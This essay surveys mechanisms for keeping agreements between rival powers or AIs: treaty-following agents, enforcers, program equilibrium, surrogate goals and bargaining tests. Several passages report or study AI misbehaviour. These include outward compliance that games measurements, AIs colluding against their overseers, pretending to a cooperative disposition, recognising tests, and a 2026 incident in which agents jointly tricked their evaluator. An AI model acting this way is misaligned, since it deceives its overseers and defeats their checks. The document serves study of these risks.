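An AI that simply refuses to help its owner cheat would do less damage. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that obey their owners unless an order would violate a chosen treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) says such an agent would spend computing time considering whether its plan was legal before carrying it out. If agents like this ran A's factories and weapons, A could not use its lead to break the agreement. But A might retrain them, or keep in reserve a model that would help it cheat.

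It is also hard to confirm that an AI would refuse to help violate an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries agree on a specification telling AIs not to help violate AI agreements. They say that current tests cannot establish what a model is inclined to do, and that training models to follow this rule may be unusually hard because the agreements will change. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that an AI can comply outwardly without regarding itself as bound, and that AI agents often find ways to satisfy a measurement while defeating its purpose.

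### A jointly designed enforcer

The parties could instead build a third force. Forethought imagines the United States and China jointly creating an impartial military run by AIs that are bound to enforce the deal.

A fairly small force might be enough. Suppose A and B each hold 2 units of arms, and an enforcer with 10 always joins the side that keeps the agreement. A would need about 20 units, ten times B's arms, before it gained more from a war than from an even split. Building up for an attack would also leave A worse off, since it would net at most 30, compared with 48 for keeping the agreement, before subtracting its share of the enforcer's 10 units. All three forces together use up 14 units, compared with 50 in the original arms race.

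However, if A captured the enforcer, it would control 12 of the 14 units, which would raise its chance of winning a war from 50% to 86%. It could then expect about 69 units from fighting. Forethought calls capturing a powerful enforcer "the highest-stakes game in town" and thinks this is one reason a world police force has never been feasible. It hopes that jointly designed AIs could be tamper-proof and have motives that are easy to verify.

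The parties would have to check a permanent enforcer as carefully as a merged successor, and keep checking it, because both parties would still exist and have a reason to corrupt it. The enforcer would also have to grow as they grew. An enforcer is more useful as a temporary guard during a merger, since it could protect the side that hands over its weapons first.

Forethought also suggests that the parties gradually combine functions they both perform, so that they come to depend on each other. European states did this with trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currency.

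### Agents that read each other's code

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how players could keep a deal without an enforcer. Each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by replacing only their own.

Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets −1. Normally both cheat. But suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise. If one player switches to a program that always cheats, the programs no longer match, so the other program cheats too and the player who switched gets 0 instead of 2.

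This is fragile, because one changed character ends the cooperation. A more flexible program cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cheats otherwise. Two such programs cooperate if they can search for long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can prove the claim itself. The programs' design makes the claim "both cooperate" true if it is provable, so there is a proof for them to find.

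Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results of this kind in the proof-checking language Lean and examined programs that see each other only partly. They proved that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other, conditional programs create no stable outcomes beyond those of the ordinary game when neither player randomises.

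They then gave eight programs imperfect information about their opponents. Transparency ran from 0, where a program learns nothing about which opponent it faces, to 1, where it knows exactly. Each program also had a level of caution, which is how likely it must think it is that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with:

| Caution | Lowest transparency that allows full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 or 0.14, depending on the kind of information |
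| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 |

A small increase in transparency can switch the outcome from cheating to cooperation. With caution at 0.8, both sides cheat in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population ends up cooperating at 0.48. A party about to hand over everything it owns would presumably be very cautious, and so would need almost complete transparency. These numbers come from eight toy programs, so they are weak evidence of how transparent real AIs would have to be.

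The results also suggest a risk to people, because Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in this game to represent AIs colluding against the humans who oversee them. The transparency that would let two AIs keep to a fair split could also help them keep to a secret agreement against their overseers.

Program equilibrium does not determine the shares. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it can guarantee for itself. At even odds, a party can get 40 by fighting, so programs can enforce a 50–50 split or a 55–45 one. A party that is certain to win can get 80, so it would not submit a program that accepts 50. The parties therefore have to submit their programs while they are still nearly equal, and be unable to withdraw them.

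Attempts to put this into practice have had mixed results. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models as players in such games. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that language models in these games have both cooperated and deceived. It also warns that agents that can simulate each other may use this ability to make new threats.

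### Agents that keep deals they would have made

An updateless AI that pulled ahead would still keep to an even split if it would have agreed to one beforehand. Leake's procedure for rival company heads relies on the winner having this disposition. In principle, the disposition could hold however large the lead, because it doesn't depend on anyone being able to retaliate.

But an AI could pretend to have this disposition. Suppose B would net 25 from the usual arms race. Staying unarmed would net B 50 if A is sincere and nothing if A is pretending, so B should stay unarmed only if it thinks A is more likely than not to be sincere.

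Ordinary tests are not enough to tell a sincere AI from a pretender. Duclaux and colleagues point out that someone who sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs cannot tell whether it cheats on others. Here, the tests would need to include the situation in which A has won, which is possible only if A cannot distinguish a simulated victory from a real one. Many AI systems may recognise when someone is testing them, so B would probably need to inspect how A reasons.

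A must also have this disposition before it learns that it is ahead. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, treats a resolution to act updatelessly as a commitment like any other. It notes that AIs may not correct their views about decision theory as they become more capable, so early design choices could have lasting effects.

### Making failure less costly

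All these devices can fail, so the parties may also want to reduce the damage if one does. They could do this with a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how they bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. They can therefore adopt it without agreeing on what would be fair.

One example is a surrogate goal. The paperclip AI could build a successor that cares slightly more about some worthless object, such as a particular rock, than about the paperclips a rival might threaten. This gives the rival more reason to threaten the rock instead. The successor gives in exactly as often as it would have for paperclips, so neither side gains bargaining power. But if the rival carries out its threat, it destroys only the rock.

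*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives another example, in which two sides award a disputed territory by lottery instead of fighting over it. Each side has the same odds in the lottery as it would have had in the war. For a prize of 100, a side with 70% odds expects 70 from the lottery, compared with 56 from war, and its rival expects 30 instead of 24.

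Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a version that leaves the incentives of the original conflict in place. The parties play out their dispute with written moves, after agreeing what each result will mean. If the result is "war", nobody fights, but the parties give an outsider the resources a war would have destroyed. The outsider has paid for this claim in advance, and the parties divide the payment. In the contest for a prize of 100, if the talks are certain to fail and the outsider pays the full expected value, the results are:

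| What the parties expect | Arms per party | Each party's net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A real war | 20 | 20 |
| A lottery at the same odds | 25 | 25 |
| A simulated war, with the outsider's payment | 20 | 30 |
| A binding equal split | 0 | 50 |

Both improvements help, but neither removes the reason to arm, because strength still determines the odds.

Replacing war with a lottery can also undermine an equal split. A leader with a 60% chance of winning expects 48 from a war, so it accepts the 50 it gets from an equal split. It expects 60 from a lottery, so it would rather let the talks fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises that making failure less harmful could encourage higher demands. It suggests that parties will agree to such an improvement only with a rival whose demands do not rise as a result, though the exact condition is still an open question. In a merger, the leader would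 have to commit to demanding no more than it would if the alternative were a real war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player will want to accept at least some improvements. The result guarantees each player the least it could receive in any efficient outcome. When two parties divide a prize, this minimum is what a party gets by giving in completely, which may be nothing. The guarantee rules out outcomes worse than surrender, such as the use of a doomsday device, but it does not protect an agreed share. The result also assumes that players can read each other's code precisely. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that the parties can verify afterwards, which may be easier.

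The parties also have to choose among the possible improvements, which is another bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared several methods on 50,000 random games of each size. Letting the players pay each other made improvements much more common and more valuable, but also tended to make the choice among them more contentious.

### Testing how models bargain

Several groups now study how AI models behave in negotiations. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether they suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one would clearly help. It has found that these models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about the subject.

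Developers could also rule out these improvements by accident. For example, a ban on an AI changing its values without human approval would normally be sensible, but if a war had killed everyone who could approve, the ban would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests a narrow exception for that case. A surrogate goal arguably works only if the AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments.

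*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to build surrogate goals into agents based on language models. In one scenario, an airline threatens to cancel a profitable route unless an airport lowers its landing fees, and the researchers vary the tone and the kind of threat. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends auditing a bargaining agent before using it, to check whether it would close deals that its owner would have authorised. The paper treats the model's capability, provider and configuration as separate influences, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better negotiator.

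These tests could reveal bad habits, but they cannot show that a model would keep an agreement after gaining a decisive lead.

### AI systems without utility functions

Merger proposals usually assume that each AI has a utility function that the parties can multiply by a weight. Current AI systems are neural networks whose goals nobody has written down as a formula. Critics of Dai's idea objected that even an AI that behaved like a utility maximiser might store its goals in a form that is hard to extract.

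Dai replied that an AI that improves itself may end up with an explicit and stable statement of its values, because this would protect it from manipulation and make cooperation easier. Dai added that AIs without such a statement could still negotiate a compromise and build a successor together. Dai compared this loosely to two people raising children, but expected it to take AIs much less effort and far fewer resources. Dai also thought that AIs with simple goals, such as paperclip maximisers, would have an advantage, which would be bad for humans.

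The second reply keeps the merger possible but makes the shares less precise. If neither parent has a utility function, a weight of 0.6 has nothing to multiply. The parents could describe the compromise in words and examples, but they might interpret these differently. They could also fix shares of resources instead of weights. Inspectors could measure those shares, but the parents would lose some of the gains from merging, such as the 20 extra paperclips and 20 extra thumbtacks in the star-system example.

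A successor built by present methods might also lack the values its parents intended. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that developers train their models to follow, but acknowledges that this training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick their evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others. Two parents could watch every step of a successor's training and still be wrong about what it would do once it controlled everything.

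This objection is strong against a merger in the near future but weaker against one between much more advanced AIs, which might understand how to build minds far better than people do now. However, those AIs would also have had more time to gain advantages over each other.

### How large a lead each device could withstand

If each device works as intended, an even split could survive these differences in strength:

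| Device | Largest lead in arms | When it has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 times | – |
| Balanced growth with retaliation | 1.67 times | Before either side can hide a decisive gain |
| System that destroys 10 units of its builder's winnings | 2.5 times | Before the lead reaches 1.67 times |
| Enforcer with five times the weaker side's arms | 10 times | Before the lead reaches 1.67 times |
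| System that destroys 30 units of its builder's winnings | Any | Before the lead reaches 1.67 times |
| Programs that neither side can withdraw | Any | Before the lead reaches 1.67 times |
| Verified disposition to keep the deal | Any | Before the leader learns that it is ahead |
| Jointly built successor | Any, after the transfer | Transfer complete before the lead reaches 1.67 times |

Retaliation lets the weaker side respond while the gap in power is still small, so it fails if the gap opens suddenly or in secret. It does not increase the largest lead under which the agreed shares can be enforced. The mechanisms that could withstand a lead of any size all require one side to verify what an AI will do in a situation it has never faced. One of these mechanisms, a jointly built successor AI, has the advantage that the merging systems can design it to be easy to inspect, and no rival remains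 to tamper with it once the transfer is complete.

The parties could combine several methods: growing in step while they build a successor, using an enforcer to guard the transfer, and agreeing to replace any war with a simulated one. The agreement would then be less likely to fail if an inspection missed a small reserve.

Timing is the hardest part, because a party must be able to bind itself before it leads, but the tools for doing so may require AI advanced enough to give one side the lead. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of devices could enforce a deal between great powers, but warns that the most promising ones would be untested when needed and might seem too strange for human leaders to trust. Companies and governments could start earlier with the parts that do not depend on advanced AI, such as registering chips and inspecting data centres.
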